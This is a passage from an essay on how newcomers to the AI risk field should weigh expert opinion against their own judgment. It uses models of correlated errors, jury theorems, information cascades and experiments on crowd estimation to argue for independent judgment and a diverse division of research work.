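If *k* people were fully independent, their average would have an error of *s*/*k*. Setting the two equal gives

*k* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

When twenty newcomers each give the same expert's view a weight of 0.9, the product of two newcomers' errors averages 0.81 and each one's squared error averages 0.90, so *r* is 0.9. The formula gives 20/18.1, which means the twenty newcomers supply about 1.1 independent judgments.

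The formula also applies to newcomers who defer to nobody, since a shared reading list is enough to correlate their errors. If the correlation *r* is 0.3, twenty newcomers count as 20/6.7, or about three, independent ones. Adding more people hardly helps, because as *n* grows the effective number approaches 1/*r*, which is 3.3.

This weakens the case for independence a good deal. The average of the twenty newcomers' own estimates now has an error of about 3.0 instead of 0.45. The best weight on the expert rises from 0.31 to 0.75, and the field's error at the best weight also rises from 0.31 to 0.75. If the newcomers put a weight of 0.9 on the expert instead, the field's error is 0.84. Excessive deference therefore raises the field's error by only about 0.09, compared with 0.50 when the newcomers' own errors were independent.

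The conflict between the individual and the field also shrinks. At 0.75, each newcomer's error is about 1.1, not much more than the best possible 0.90.

The correlation of 0.3 is invented, and nobody knows the real figure for newcomers to AI risk. The correlation matters more than the number of newcomers. With a correlation of 0.3, unlimited recruitment could reduce the field's error only from 0.75 to 0.73. Recruiting people who learned about the subject in different ways could reduce it much further, as long as they are about as accurate as other newcomers.

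### Votes between research directions

The form's second question asks for a choice instead of a number, and choices can't be averaged. *Optimizing Individual and Collective Reliability* (Daoust 2022) illustrates the difference with two examples. In the first, three people misjudge the weight of an ox by +120, −60 and −30 pounds, so their average estimate is off by only 10 pounds. In the second, thirteen jurors must decide who killed Smith, and the killer is Bob. Seven overrate the evidence against Anna and vote for her, while six overrate the evidence against Carl. The jurors' errors point in different directions, but the majority still convicts Anna.

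The jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785, gives a different reason why groups can choose well. If independent voters choose between two answers, and each is right with the same probability, above one half, then adding voters (keeping the number odd to avoid ties) always raises the chance of a correct majority, and enough voters bring it as close to certainty as one likes. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the expected number of correct votes is about 61, and the number rarely strays by more than ten, so the majority is right about 98% of the time. If a hundred of them copy the remaining one, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

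Even partial copying can make the majority much less accurate. Suppose one of the 101 votes first, and each of the others copies that vote with some probability and otherwise votes on their own judgment. If the probability of copying is 10%, the majority is right about 90% of the time. At 20% it is right about 72% of the time, and at 50% it is no more accurate than the first voter.

When the leader is wrong, a voter gets the answer right only by not copying the leader and judging correctly. If each voter copies with probability *q*, this happens with probability 0.6 × (1 − *q*), which is below one half once *q* exceeds one sixth. Beyond that point, a large group makes almost every mistake its leader makes.

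Leaders are usually more accurate than their followers. If the leader is right 80% of the time and each follower 60%, it takes a majority vote of seventeen independent followers to match the leader, so a smaller group does better if everyone copies. The same was true of the averages, where the threshold was eleven.

Having leaders does not always make votes dependent, either. Estlund, in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues against several earlier writers that common influences such as opinion leaders do not easily settle whether votes are independent. For example, if each member of a group consults a different adviser and the advisers' mistakes are independent, the votes can be independent too, and each voter is more accurate than before. Dependence becomes a problem when many voters consult the same adviser.

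A more basic objection to the theorem applies even to groups with no leader. Suppose the voters share a reading list. On 80% of questions the list favors the right answer, and each voter is right with probability 0.7. On the other 20% it favors the wrong answer, and each voter is right with probability 0.2. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall, as before, and nobody copies anybody. But a majority of 101 voters gets nearly all of the first kind of question right and nearly all of the second kind wrong, so it is right about 80% of the time instead of 98%. A larger group would do no better. *Jury Theorems*, the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, describes both of Condorcet's conclusions as controversial. Later theorems with different premises show that a small group can be best, or that even enormous groups remain fallible.

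Daoust adds that a newcomer can harm a group by becoming more reliable, even if she copies nobody's votes. He imagines a jury whose cases are 65% ordinary and 35% special. Regular jurors are right 99% of the time on ordinary cases and 50% of the time on special ones. Erratic jurors, who reason in an unorthodox way, are right 10% of the time on ordinary cases and 90% of the time on special ones. Overall, the regular jurors are right 82% of the time and the erratic ones 38%.

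A majority vote of five regular jurors is right about 82.5% of the time. Replacing two of them with erratic jurors raises that to about 91%. The three remaining regular jurors can nearly always produce a correct majority in ordinary cases on their own, and the erratic pair's votes help produce one in many of the special cases. If an erratic juror adopts the regular jurors' methods because of her poor record, she more than doubles her own accuracy but makes the jury less accurate.

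The figures are extreme. Using the regular methods on ordinary cases and her own on special ones would solve the problem only if she could tell them apart, as Daoust points out, and often she can't. He thinks the same thing could happen among experts who screen research proposals for a funding agency by voting separately on each one. An officer who replaced every screener with a poor record might lose the only person who recognised a certain kind of good proposal. In AI risk, an erratic juror with a useful speciality looks the same as somebody who is bad at the subject, unless there is a long record of answers to check.

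### Guessing in turn

In all these cases the newcomers defer to an expert or a leader whose view is fixed. But newcomers often defer to the general opinion of the field, which includes the views of earlier newcomers. This raises the problem of how to get the wisdom of a crowd from people who respond humbly to what others tell them. Skipper's *Wise Groups and Humble Persons* sets out to solve it.

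A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* reported some simulations of this, which were unpublished at the time. People estimate a cow's weight one after another. Each makes an observation of their own, which scatters around the true weight, and also sees the average of all the guesses so far. Their guess is

*D* × (crowd average) + (1 − *D*) × (own observation),

where *D* is the degree of deference and is the same for everybody.

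The more people deferred, the more slowly the crowd's estimate approached the true weight, though it always got there eventually unless deference was total. Individual guesses were most accurate at about 78% deference. Beyond that, the crowd learned so slowly that people gained less by deferring to it.

The slowdown follows from the rule itself. Suppose *n* people have guessed, with average *m*, and the next person observes *x*. Her guess differs from *m* by (1 − *D*)(*x* − *m*). It is one guess among *n* + 1, so it moves the average by

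(1 − *D*)(*x* − *m*)/(*n* + 1).

Each person therefore corrects the average by only a fraction 1 − *D* of what an independent guesser would. At each step, the average's existing error is multiplied by 1 − (1 − *D*)/(*n* + 1). Over a long queue, the product of these factors is roughly *n*^(−(1 − *D*)), so the squared error inherited from early members falls as *n*^(−2(1 − *D*)).

The later observations also add errors of their own, whose contribution to the crowd's squared error falls at least as fast as the slower of 1/*n* and the inherited part. If *D* is above one half, the inherited part is the slower of the two and determines the crowd's accuracy in the long run. At 78% deference the exponent is −0.44, so ten times as many people cut the squared error by a factor of 10^0.44, or about 2.75, compared with 10 if they were independent.

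In this model, early guesses continue to influence the crowd's average long after they are made. If the first person reports what she observed and everyone after her defers at 78%, her observation still makes up about 39% of the average after a hundred guesses, compared with 1% in an independent crowd. The average of the hundred guesses is about as accurate as the average of six independent ones.

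Light deference reduces the crowd's accuracy much less. At 25% deference, the squared error eventually falls as 1/*n*, as it does without deference, and the crowd needs only about an eighth more people to reach the same accuracy.

A person arriving late in the queue is strongly tempted to skip the observation. The commenter compared someone who follows the group's rule with someone who just repeats the current average, and the second person did better when the group's deference was below about 78%. But repeating the average adds nothing to the crowd's knowledge, so a crowd of people who all did it would stop learning.

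The commenter likened this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if nobody had. The comparison is slightly too strong, because pure copying stops benefiting the individual once the group is deferential enough. The commenter therefore expected people to end up at a level of deference that was very high and bad for the group, but not the worst possible.

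The exact percentages deserve little weight. The commenter found that the best level of deference for individuals dropped to about 65% if inaccuracy was squared, as in the worked example, and to about 45% if people copied a noisy impression of the crowd's view instead of the exact average. The simulations also assumed that making observations took no effort, although it would be absurd for every scientist to repeat every experiment before believing the result. The derivation of the slowdown does not depend on the simulations and holds for any group that follows the rule.

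Deference also does more damage in the long run in the first model than in the queue. Newcomers who give a fixed expert a weight of 0.9 can never get the field's error below 0.81, however many of them there are. In the queue the error keeps falling, because each guess adds a little new information to the average that later people defer to. A field whose experts keep learning from newcomers would behave more like the queue. If Walter has not changed his mind in fifteen years, the first model describes his followers better.

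### Who takes the average

The correlation between newcomers' errors does harm only when someone combines their estimates, as surveys of experts and forecasters do. But a newcomer mostly influences the field through the job she takes or the project she chooses, and she bases that choice on her own belief. If the twenty newcomers all use the weight of 0.31 that is best for the average, and nobody takes the average, each of them acts on an estimate with an error of 4.38 when she could have had one with an error of 0.90, and the field gains nothing.

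The calculations also assume that people's reports are combined by a plain average. A funder who knew Walter's estimate and the weight each applicant gave it could instead recover the applicants' own estimates. Ines, for example, reached her all-things-considered estimate of 2038 by giving Walter's 2035 a weight of 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 × 2035 from 2038 and dividing the remainder by 0.2 gives back her own 2050. The funder could do this for every applicant, average the results and then decide for herself how much weight Walter deserves, so the applicants' deference would do the field no harm. But a real funder rarely knows whom each applicant has deferred to, let alone how much, and a plain average of the forms leaves Walter's error in place.

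The last assumption is that the errors do not amount to one shared bias. Nobre and Fontanari's experiments show how much a shared bias can matter even when people guess independently. Besides the jar, they asked 139 students to estimate the length of a strip of paper and the number of pages in a book. The last column of the table, calculated from the spreads they report, gives the crowd's squared error as a share of the average individual squared error, which is the part that averaging the guesses did not remove.

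| Task | True value | Crowd's average | Crowd's error | Share of individual squared error left after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper strip | 22.4 cm | 22.0 cm | 1.8% | about 1% |
| Candies in a jar | 636 | 531 | 16.5% | about 18% |
| Pages in a book | 784 | 561 | 28.4% | about 55% |

For the strip, almost all the students' errors cancelled out. For the book, most of the average squared error came from a shared tendency to guess too low, which adding more students would not have fixed. For the jar, groups of five had the highest chance of getting within 5% of the truth, at 14%, because larger groups settled more reliably on the wrong number. Nobre and Fontanari conclude that crowds' reputation comes from selective attention. People remember the ox-weighing contest that Francis Galton analysed in 1907, where the average guess was off by less than 1%, and forget the failures.

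In the running example, a shared bias would make the benefit of independence small relative to the field's total error. The previous section described people who joined the field because they were already worried, and who overestimated the danger by 2.9 units. If the expert and all twenty newcomers share that overestimate, it adds about 8.4 to the field's error at every weight. Moving from a weight of 0.9 to 0.31 then reduces the error from about 9.2 to 8.7, or around 5%, compared with more than 60% without the bias.

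The value of independent judgment to the AI risk field therefore depends on whether its members' mistakes are more like those about the paper strip or those about the book. Nobre and Fontanari could work out the difference because they had counted the book's pages. Nobody can do this yet for the arrival of transformative AI.

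## What happens when people see each other's answers

The calculations so far assume that newcomers defer by a fixed amount. Real people see some of each other's answers and decide for themselves how far to move. Nobody can yet score forecasts of transformative AI, so the evidence on how this affects the crowd comes from questions with known answers, such as the length of a border or a company's quarterly earnings. Contact between people makes the crowd's answers worse in some of these studies and better in others.

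### How sensible people copy a mistake

An information cascade begins when people do best by copying others, whatever their own evidence suggests. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes the process with abstract "high" and "low" signals, but an example with coloured balls is easier to follow.

Two urns stand behind a screen. The red urn holds two red balls and one blue, and the blue urn holds two blue and one red. A coin toss decides which urn is used. People then come up one at a time, draw a ball from that urn, look at it, put it back and announce which urn they think it came from. Everyone hears the earlier guesses, but nobody sees another person's ball. A correct guess wins a prize.

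Jonas goes first and draws a red ball. A red ball is twice as likely to come from the red urn, so the odds are 2 to 1 that the urn is red, and he says "red". Everyone can work out from his answer what he drew.

Priya comes next. If she draws red, the odds rise to 4 to 1 and she says "red". If she draws blue, her ball and Jonas's cancel out, so she tosses a coin. Suppose she says "red".

Then Ines draws a blue ball. Jonas's guess favours red by 2 to 1. Priya's guess is weaker evidence, because she might have drawn blue and tossed a coin. She would say "red" five times in six if the urn were red and four times in six if it were blue, so her guess favours red by 5 to 4. Together the two guesses give odds of 5 to 2 for red, and Ines's blue ball halves them to 5 to 4. Red is still more likely, at about 56%, so Ines says "red".

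The third person would have said "red" whatever she drew, so her guess gives the fourth person no information. He faces the same odds of 5 to 2, and he copies too. The thousandth person hears 999 guesses of "red", which together give no more information than the guesses of Jonas and Priya. This happens without anyone in the queue reasoning badly or wanting to fit in.

An endless queue settles on the wrong urn two times in seven, or about 29% of the time. Suppose the urn is red. Jonas and Priya both say "red" with probability 5/9 and both say "blue" with probability 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree, their guesses cancel, and Ines is in the same position Jonas was. Correct cascades therefore outnumber wrong ones by 5 to 2. Jonas, who has only his own ball to go on, is wrong 33% of the time, so the queue does only slightly better than one person. If 101 people instead wrote down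 the colours they drew and went with the majority, they would be wrong less than once in a thousand times.

For people who are each right with probability *p*, the chance that the queue settles on the right answer is

*p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²)).

The voters in the previous section were each right 60% of the time, and the majority of 101 of them voting independently was right 98% of the time. If they instead answer one at a time and see the earlier answers, their chance of settling on the right answer is 63%. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that even when each person's evidence is barely better than chance, the probability that ten people answer without starting a cascade is below 0.1%.

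The order in which people speak strongly affects how reliable the group is. If the best-informed person goes first, everyone else copies, and the group is only as reliable as that one person. Everyone from the third person on would do better if the first speaker were slightly less accurate than the rest instead of slightly more, because the second person would then use her own evidence and the others could learn from it. It might therefore be best for the least informed to speak first, but Bikhchandani and colleagues admit that this order is unlikely to arise by itself, and in AI risk Walter published his view long before Ines had one.

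Two conditions keep a cascade going. People see each other's guesses but not the balls they drew, and they choose between only a few options. If they also saw the balls, contrary evidence would pile up and eventually reverse a wrong consensus. When people can answer with any number, each answer can carry a little of the evidence behind it, and the queue generally converges on the truth, as it did for the people guessing a cow's weight in the previous section. An observer can learn something from the size of the change if Ines moves her date from 2035 to 2038. But if she leans weakly towards AI control and follows Walter into interpretability, her choice looks the same as that of somebody who had no doubts. Cascades are therefore a greater danger for the form's question about research directions than for its question about dates.

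Cascades also break easily, since a long one is based on no more evidence than a short one. Suppose each person has one piece of evidence, which is right 75% of the time. With no public evidence, a queue of a thousand people has an 81% chance of ending in the correct cascade. If an average of one extra piece of evidence per thousand people becomes public, the chance rises to 86%, and with ten it rises to 98%. A field that gets even occasional public evidence should make far fewer lasting mistakes of this kind.

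Bikhchandani and colleagues also collect possible historical cases, which are less convincing than the model. In one New Mexico village, the share of 84 growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947. Two years later it was 3%, because the villagers had decided the corn tasted worse. The same thing would have happened without a cascade if everybody in the village had tasted the corn and disliked it.

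### Cascades in the laboratory

In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, Anderson and Holt (1997) had volunteers play the urn game. Each volunteer privately saw a draw from a hidden urn, then predicted in turn which of two urns it had come from. Correct predictions earned money. When the early predictions agreed, a volunteer's best strategy was to follow them, whatever their own draw was. Cascades, in which volunteers did this, formed in most of the rounds where they were possible.

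People do set aside their own evidence when doing so helps them, even without social pressure. But the volunteers had an advantage over newcomers to AI risk because they knew what was in the urns and that everybody's draw was as good as their own. Ines does not know how many of the people working on interpretability chose it on their own evidence. If she assumes they all did, she will be far more certain than odds of 5 to 2 justify.

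Urn experiments also leave out ordinary knowledge, which varies from person to person. Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, asked people in turn which of two answers to a question was correct. Only some could see how often earlier participants had chosen each answer. Those who could were more accurate individually, but their majorities were wrong more often. In a second experiment, conducted online with larger groups, later answers eventually corrected early mistakes on easy questions, but wrong majorities persisted on hard ones.

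The argument about deference predicts this pattern, in which members do better individually but worse as a group. The difference between easy and hard questions also fits the arithmetic. On easy questions, most people have good evidence of their own, so many will contradict a wrong majority, but on hard questions few feel sure enough to do so.

### Forecasting company earnings

The closest real-world match is Estimize, a website where professional analysts, amateurs and students forecast companies' upcoming quarterly earnings. The site combines their forecasts into a consensus that investors can use. Zhi Da and Xing Huang studied it in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (2020).

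Users could look at other people's forecasts before entering their own, and the site recorded who had looked. Those who looked at more forecasts put less weight on their own information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate because it left out their private information. When influential users made early mistakes, these tended to stay in the consensus until the company reported.

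Such records cannot establish cause. People might look at others' forecasts more often when they know little about a company, and the consensus for that company might be poor anyway. Da and Huang therefore worked with Estimize to hide the other forecasts for randomly selected stocks and users. The consensus was more accurate when users had forecast without seeing the others, and Estimize then moved to a "blind" design, in which users forecast before they see the crowd's figures.

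Both effects appeared in the queue of cow-guessers, where moving towards the running average helped each guesser but slowed the crowd's learning. On Estimize, the collective loss falls on an investor who reads only the consensus. In AI risk, the corresponding person is a funder reading many applications.

Forecasting earnings on Estimize differs from judging AI risk in important ways. A company reports its earnings within weeks, which limits how long a shared mistake can last and lets forecasters learn whose figures to trust. Estimize users also start with varied private information, such as knowledge of a company's products, which a crowd loses when its members copy each other.

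### Revising a first guess in Zurich

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports a much-cited experiment in which, unlike in these studies, everyone answered alone before seeing other people's answers.

The 144 participants, recruited through the Swiss university ETH Zurich, took part in twelve sessions of twelve people. They sat in separate cubicles and estimated the answers to six questions about Swiss geography and crime, five times in a row for each question. For two questions they saw nothing of the others' estimates, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw everyone's estimates from all previous rounds. An estimate within 10% of the truth earned 1.40 Swiss francs, and less accurate ones earned less or nothing, with no reward for agreeing with the others.

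The students' first guesses were often wrong by a factor of ten or more. A few enormous guesses pulled the ordinary average far above the truth, so Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms. A guess ten times too high then cancels out a guess ten times too low.

| Question | True value | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre in Switzerland | 184 | 2,644 | 132 |
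| Length of the Swiss–Italian border (km) | 734 | 1,959 | 338 |
| Zurich's population gain in 2006 | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 |
| Murders in Switzerland in 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 |
| Rapes in Switzerland in 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 |
| Assaults in Switzerland in 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 |

The ordinary average of the guesses was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21% of cases, while the geometric mean was closer in 77%. The crowd's accuracy therefore depended on the averaging method. Anyone who averages dates for transformative AI faces a similar choice, because a few forecasters will always name a date centuries away, and those dates pull the ordinary average later.

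When Lorenz and colleagues let students see each other's estimates, the estimates within each group became much less varied. The truth ended up nearer the edge of the group's estimates, so a range had to include roughly one more person's estimate at each end to contain it. The students also became more confident, although the crowd's error did not change significantly.

The paper's title suggests more damage than the study found. By the identity in the previous section, if the variance falls and the crowd's error doesn't change, the members must have become more accurate on average. The crowd's error even fell a little, which Lorenz and colleagues attributed to luck in the design, because they had shown the ordinary average, which was too high, to people whose guesses were mostly too low. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) lists Farrell's later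 reanalysis of the Zurich data among several studies in which contact made individuals more accurate without making the crowd less accurate.

*Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* reports a similar gain in an online game where people in groups of six judged proportions by eye. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median error was 11.9 when they answered alone, 10.0 after they saw the others' answers, and 9.8 after another round.

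The Zurich experiment is still bad news for a funder who uses agreement to judge reliability. If she had seen only the final estimates, they would have fallen in a narrow range and come from confident people, but the truth would often have been near the edge of that range or outside it. Her best estimate would have been about as good as one based on the initial answers, but she would have trusted it too much.

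### When one person is in the middle

In the Zurich study everyone saw the same information, but in a research field some people have many readers and others have none. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested whether this difference matters in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*.

In a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, everybody starts with an estimate and in each round replaces it with a weighted average of their own estimate and those of the people they listen to. Under very general conditions, the group eventually agrees on a weighted average of the first estimates. A person's weight in that final average depends on how much others listen to her, how much others listen to those people, and how far she holds on to her own view.

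Suppose the twenty newcomers from the worked example talk with the expert, and the errors in everyone's first estimates are independent. In every round, each newcomer gives 10% of the weight to her own estimate and splits the rest evenly among the other twenty people. The expert gives 90% to his own estimate and splits the rest evenly among the newcomers. When people split the weight evenly like this, each person's final influence is proportional to 1 divided by the share they give to others, so the expert counts nine times as much as any newcomer. That is the best weighting here, because his squared error is a ninth of theirs. The group ends up agreeing on an estimate with an error of 0.31, the lowest anyone could get from these 21 estimates.

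That is also better for the newcomers. A newcomer who privately gave the expert a weight of 0.9 had an error of 0.90. The others in the conversation don't need to know who the expert is, as long as the expert knows.

If the newcomers instead give their 90% to the expert alone, they defer just as heavily, but he ends up with 90% of the influence. The group's error is then 0.81, almost the same as that of the expert-copying field in the previous section.

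The table adds two variations, one where everybody is equally stubborn and one where the stubborn person is a newcomer. The last column assumes that the newcomers have read the same material, so their errors have a correlation of 0.3.

| Who listens to whom | Expert's share of the final answer | Error if newcomers are independent | Error if their errors correlate at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All listen to all, expert revises least | 31% | 0.31 | 1.53 |
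| All listen to all, everyone revises equally | 5% | 0.41 | 2.74 |
| Newcomers listen only to the expert | 90% | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| All listen to all, one newcomer revises least | 3% | 1.07 | 3.27 |

An open conversation does clearly better than one dominated by an expert when the newcomers have separate evidence. It does clearly worse when they have all read the same things, because the expert is then outnumbered by people repeating the same mistake. A stubborn person who is wrong can do more harm than a dominant expert.

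Becker and colleagues ran the experiment online. They randomly assigned participants to networks in which everyone had the same number of connections, to networks with a highly connected central person, or to a control group. The tasks were trivia-like estimates, such as the number of gumballs in a jar. Everyone first answered alone. People in the networks then saw others' estimates and revised their own, while the control group revised without seeing any.

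The group's average became more accurate in the equal networks. In the centralised networks, the central person's estimate dominated, and the group was as likely to get worse as better. The control group matters because people given a second try might improve without any help.

DeGroot's model alone does not predict the improvement. If all members have equal influence and revise equally, their average should not change. It moved because accurate people revised less, as the expert does in the top row of the table. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, had found the same tendency in the Zurich data. They proposed comparing each person's answers before and after contact and giving extra weight to those who hardly moved.

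Centralisation does not always do harm, though. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and concluded that a network's effect depends on how the first estimates are distributed. On the Zurich questions, for example, the ordinary average beat individual guesses in only 21% of cases. A group that had followed one student picked at random would therefore usually have done better than a group that had converged on its average, although the first group would occasionally have been wrong by a factor of a hundred.

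### Groups that share their reasons

In a university press release about the 2017 experiment, *New findings refute groupthink, proving that wisdom of crowds can prevail* (2017), Damon Centola said that letting people talk and argue for their views was much better than letting opinion leaders rule the crowd. The experiment could not establish the benefit of talking and arguing, because participants saw only each other's numbers.

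Better evidence on this comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported on its first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014). They scored volunteers' forecasts of world events by squared error once the outcomes were known. They assigned some volunteers to work alone and others to online teams that shared information and discussed their reasons. The teams were more accurate. A short course in probability also helped, as did grouping the first year's best performers into elite teams for the second.

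Teams in a forecasting tournament have several advantages over a research field. Members hear each other's arguments, so good evidence can change everyone's forecast even if it came from a junior member. They also receive scores, so they can learn who deserves attention. Because there are many teams, an error that spreads through one may not reach the others, and whoever combines the teams' forecasts still has several partly separate judgments. If all the forecasters had joined one big team, each might have been just as accurate, but their combined forecast might have been worse.

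Smaller experiments on discussion have had conflicting results. In Becker's account, Gustafson and colleagues found in 1973 that verbal discussion improved estimates while written feedback did not, but several later experiments with written numbers did find an improvement. He suggests the 1973 study may have been too small to detect an improvement from written feedback. Navajas and colleagues found in 2018 that small groups who deliberated were more accurate than large crowds of independent people, and participants said explicit arguments were an important part of their discussions.

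Sharing arguments carries some risks that sharing numbers doesn't. If all twenty newcomers read the same persuasive essay by Walter, they will all pick up any flaw in it, and each will believe that she has thought the question through. The finance paper *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* also cites evidence that people change their predictions for the worse when they see how confident others are.

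### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less once we ask what people had to do before they saw anyone else's answer.

| Study | Answered alone first? | What people then saw | Effect on the group's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and van de Rijt | No | Counts of earlier answers | Worse |
| Da and Huang | No | Other users' forecasts | Worse |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Yes | The average, or everyone's estimates | About the same |
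| Becker and colleagues, equal networks | Yes | Several others' estimates | Better |
| Becker and colleagues, centralised networks | Yes | Mainly one person's estimate | As likely worse as better |

In the studies where seeing others' answers harmed the group, people saw them before giving their own. When people had already committed to an answer, the group did no worse on average, and it did better if nobody dominated.

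The urn game shows why this should be so. If 101 people each draw a ball and write down a guess before hearing anyone else's, then see the totals and guess again, they will all copy the majority. Their second guesses will be as uniform as in any cascade, but they will be right more than 99.9% of the time. The only change from before is that everyone records their own evidence before anyone copies.

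The studies compared here also differ in their tasks, their group sizes and whether people answered in turn or all at once. A single experiment that varied all these things together would make the comparison stronger. But Frey and van de Rijt's study and Da and Huang's study each varied only what people could see, and both found the same harm.

The effect of seeing other people's answers also seems to depend on whether people give a number or make a choice. The improvement in Becker's equal networks relied on accurate people being less easily swayed. For choices between two options, he reports, confident people tend to be more accurate only when the majority is already right. When the majority is wrong, the most confident people tend to be wrong too, and conversation may spread the mistake.

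### From Swiss borders to AI risk

A student in Zurich guessing the number of murders in Switzerland is like Ines in some ways. Both have a vague idea of the answer, can see what others think, and want to be right. But the student learned the true figure a few minutes after guessing, whereas Ines may wait decades to find out whether she was right.

Where contact helped, much of the benefit came from feedback. Tournament organisers could form elite teams only because they had a year of scores. In the model of cascades, a few public draws per thousand people prevent most lasting errors. AI risk has some public evidence of this kind, such as test results for new models, but that evidence bears more directly on what systems can do now than on whether a research direction will prevent a catastrophe in fifteen years.

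On AI risk, the people who resist changing their answers are also less likely to be the accurate ones. Someone who has driven along the Swiss–Italian border knows that she knows something about its length and will hold to her guess. In AI risk, people may be hard to move because they know more, or because they joined the field already convinced. An early believer who shares a common overestimate and has been committed to it for fifteen years would behave like the expert in the model and get the same extra influence. Without scores, neither the newcomers nor the expert himself could tell the difference.

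Influence is probably stronger outside the laboratory. Lorenz and colleagues deliberately left out leaders, persuasion and group pressure, and showed people only numbers from anonymous strangers. Walter has a name, a record of publications and perhaps a say in whether Ines gets the fellowship. Lorenz and colleagues suspected that herding would be worse on questions with no settled answer, such as long-term climate predictions. A gloomy forecast can also lead governments to act and so change the outcome, which makes it hard to say afterwards whether the crowd was right. Some people in the AI risk field already suspect that its timelines have spread by copying.

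Copying does less harm when people have the same information. The volunteers in the urn game each held a separate piece of evidence, and Estimize users knew different things about different companies. Twenty newcomers who have spent three months on the same reading list have much less to lose by listening to an expert (see the last column of the network table). The loss would be greatest when newcomers arrive with knowledge the field lacks, for instance from a career in economics or computer security, and put it aside because everyone around them seems to have settled the question.

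## Why a field needs people working on less favoured ideas

An economist who joins the field and puts aside what she knows about automation may also give up the project she would have based on it. The field then loses both her own estimate and her work. It can lose a good idea even when everyone's estimates are reasonable, because people find out whether an idea works mainly by trying it.

### Stopping too soon

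A gambler doesn't know which of two slot machines pays out at a higher rate. With each coin he can exploit the machine that has done better so far or explore the other one. Statisticians call this a two-armed bandit problem. They took it up in the 1950s because doctors running medical trials face the same choice. The doctors want to learn which treatment works, but they also want to give each patient the one that looks better now.

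Suppose Ines can spend each year either using an established method, which produces 1 unit of useful results, or testing a new one, which produces nothing unless the test succeeds. The new method has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is, each year's test has a 50% chance of success; otherwise, every test fails. One success proves that the method is sound and is worth 8 units to anybody who can then use it.

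Her first test has a 1 in 4 chance of success, so it is worth 2 units on average and costs her 1. If it fails, the probability that the method is sound falls to 1/3, and a second test is worth 1/6 × 8, or 1.33. After two failures the probability is 1/5 and a third test is worth 0.8, less than the cost, so she stops. If the method is sound, there is a 1 in 4 chance that both tests fail and she gives up on it.

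If twenty researchers could all use the method, a success would be worth 160 units to them together. After two failures, another test would be worth 16 units to the group, and testing would remain worthwhile until the seventh failure. A group that stopped then would abandon a sound method less than 1% of the time.

But each researcher does all the work of her own test and gets only a twentieth of the benefit. If she counts only her own gain, she stops after two failures, no matter whose they were. If Jonas and Priya each try the method once, fail and report it, the other eighteen will leave it alone and hope that someone else tries again. They are right that the method probably doesn't work, since the chance of that is now 80%. The group loses because no one tests the method again, and correcting its members' beliefs would not help.

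### The same beliefs and different work

*The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) illustrates the same problem with eighteenth-century chemistry. In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe accepted the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a special substance. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced it. Kitcher imagines that the evidence favoured phlogiston by 51 to 49 until noon on 23 April 1787, when an experiment by Lavoisier reversed the figures. If every chemist had worked on the better-supported theory, all of them would have worked on phlogiston that morning and on the new chemistry soon after. Anyone in charge of chemistry would have wanted some chemists working on each theory throughout.

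He also gives real cases. By the 1790s Joseph Priestley was one of the few chemists still trying to revive phlogiston theory, and Kitcher thinks chemistry was better off because someone gave it every chance. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. A few geologists, including Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift anyway, and it turned out to be largely right.

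Arguments about deference often confuse diversity of belief with diversity of work. A field has diversity of belief if its members disagree about what is true or promising, and diversity of work if they spend their time on different things. Twenty people who agree about everything can still divide up the projects. Funding can also lead people who privately disagree to work on the same project.

Kitcher considered whether the distinction between believing a theory and working on it solves the problem, since everyone could believe the better theory while some people worked on the other. He thought it does only if scientists see themselves as part of a community. A scientist has good reason to develop a theory she thinks is false if she wants the whole community to find the truth. If she cares only about the truth of her own beliefs, she has little reason to, because she will probably pick up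 more false beliefs by doing so.

A small example shows how much dividing the work can matter. Ines and nineteen other researchers must each choose between approaches A and B. All twenty assign a probability of 0.6 to A being the workable approach, 0.3 to B, and 0.1 to neither. Each researcher on the workable approach has an independent 20% chance of making it succeed, and work on an unworkable approach achieves nothing.

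If *n* people work on A, the chance that they all fail even though A is workable is 0.8^*n*. The field's chance of success is therefore

0.6 × (1 − 0.8^*n*) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.8^(20 − *n*)).

| People on A | People on B | Field's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.59 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 8 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 20 | 0.30 |

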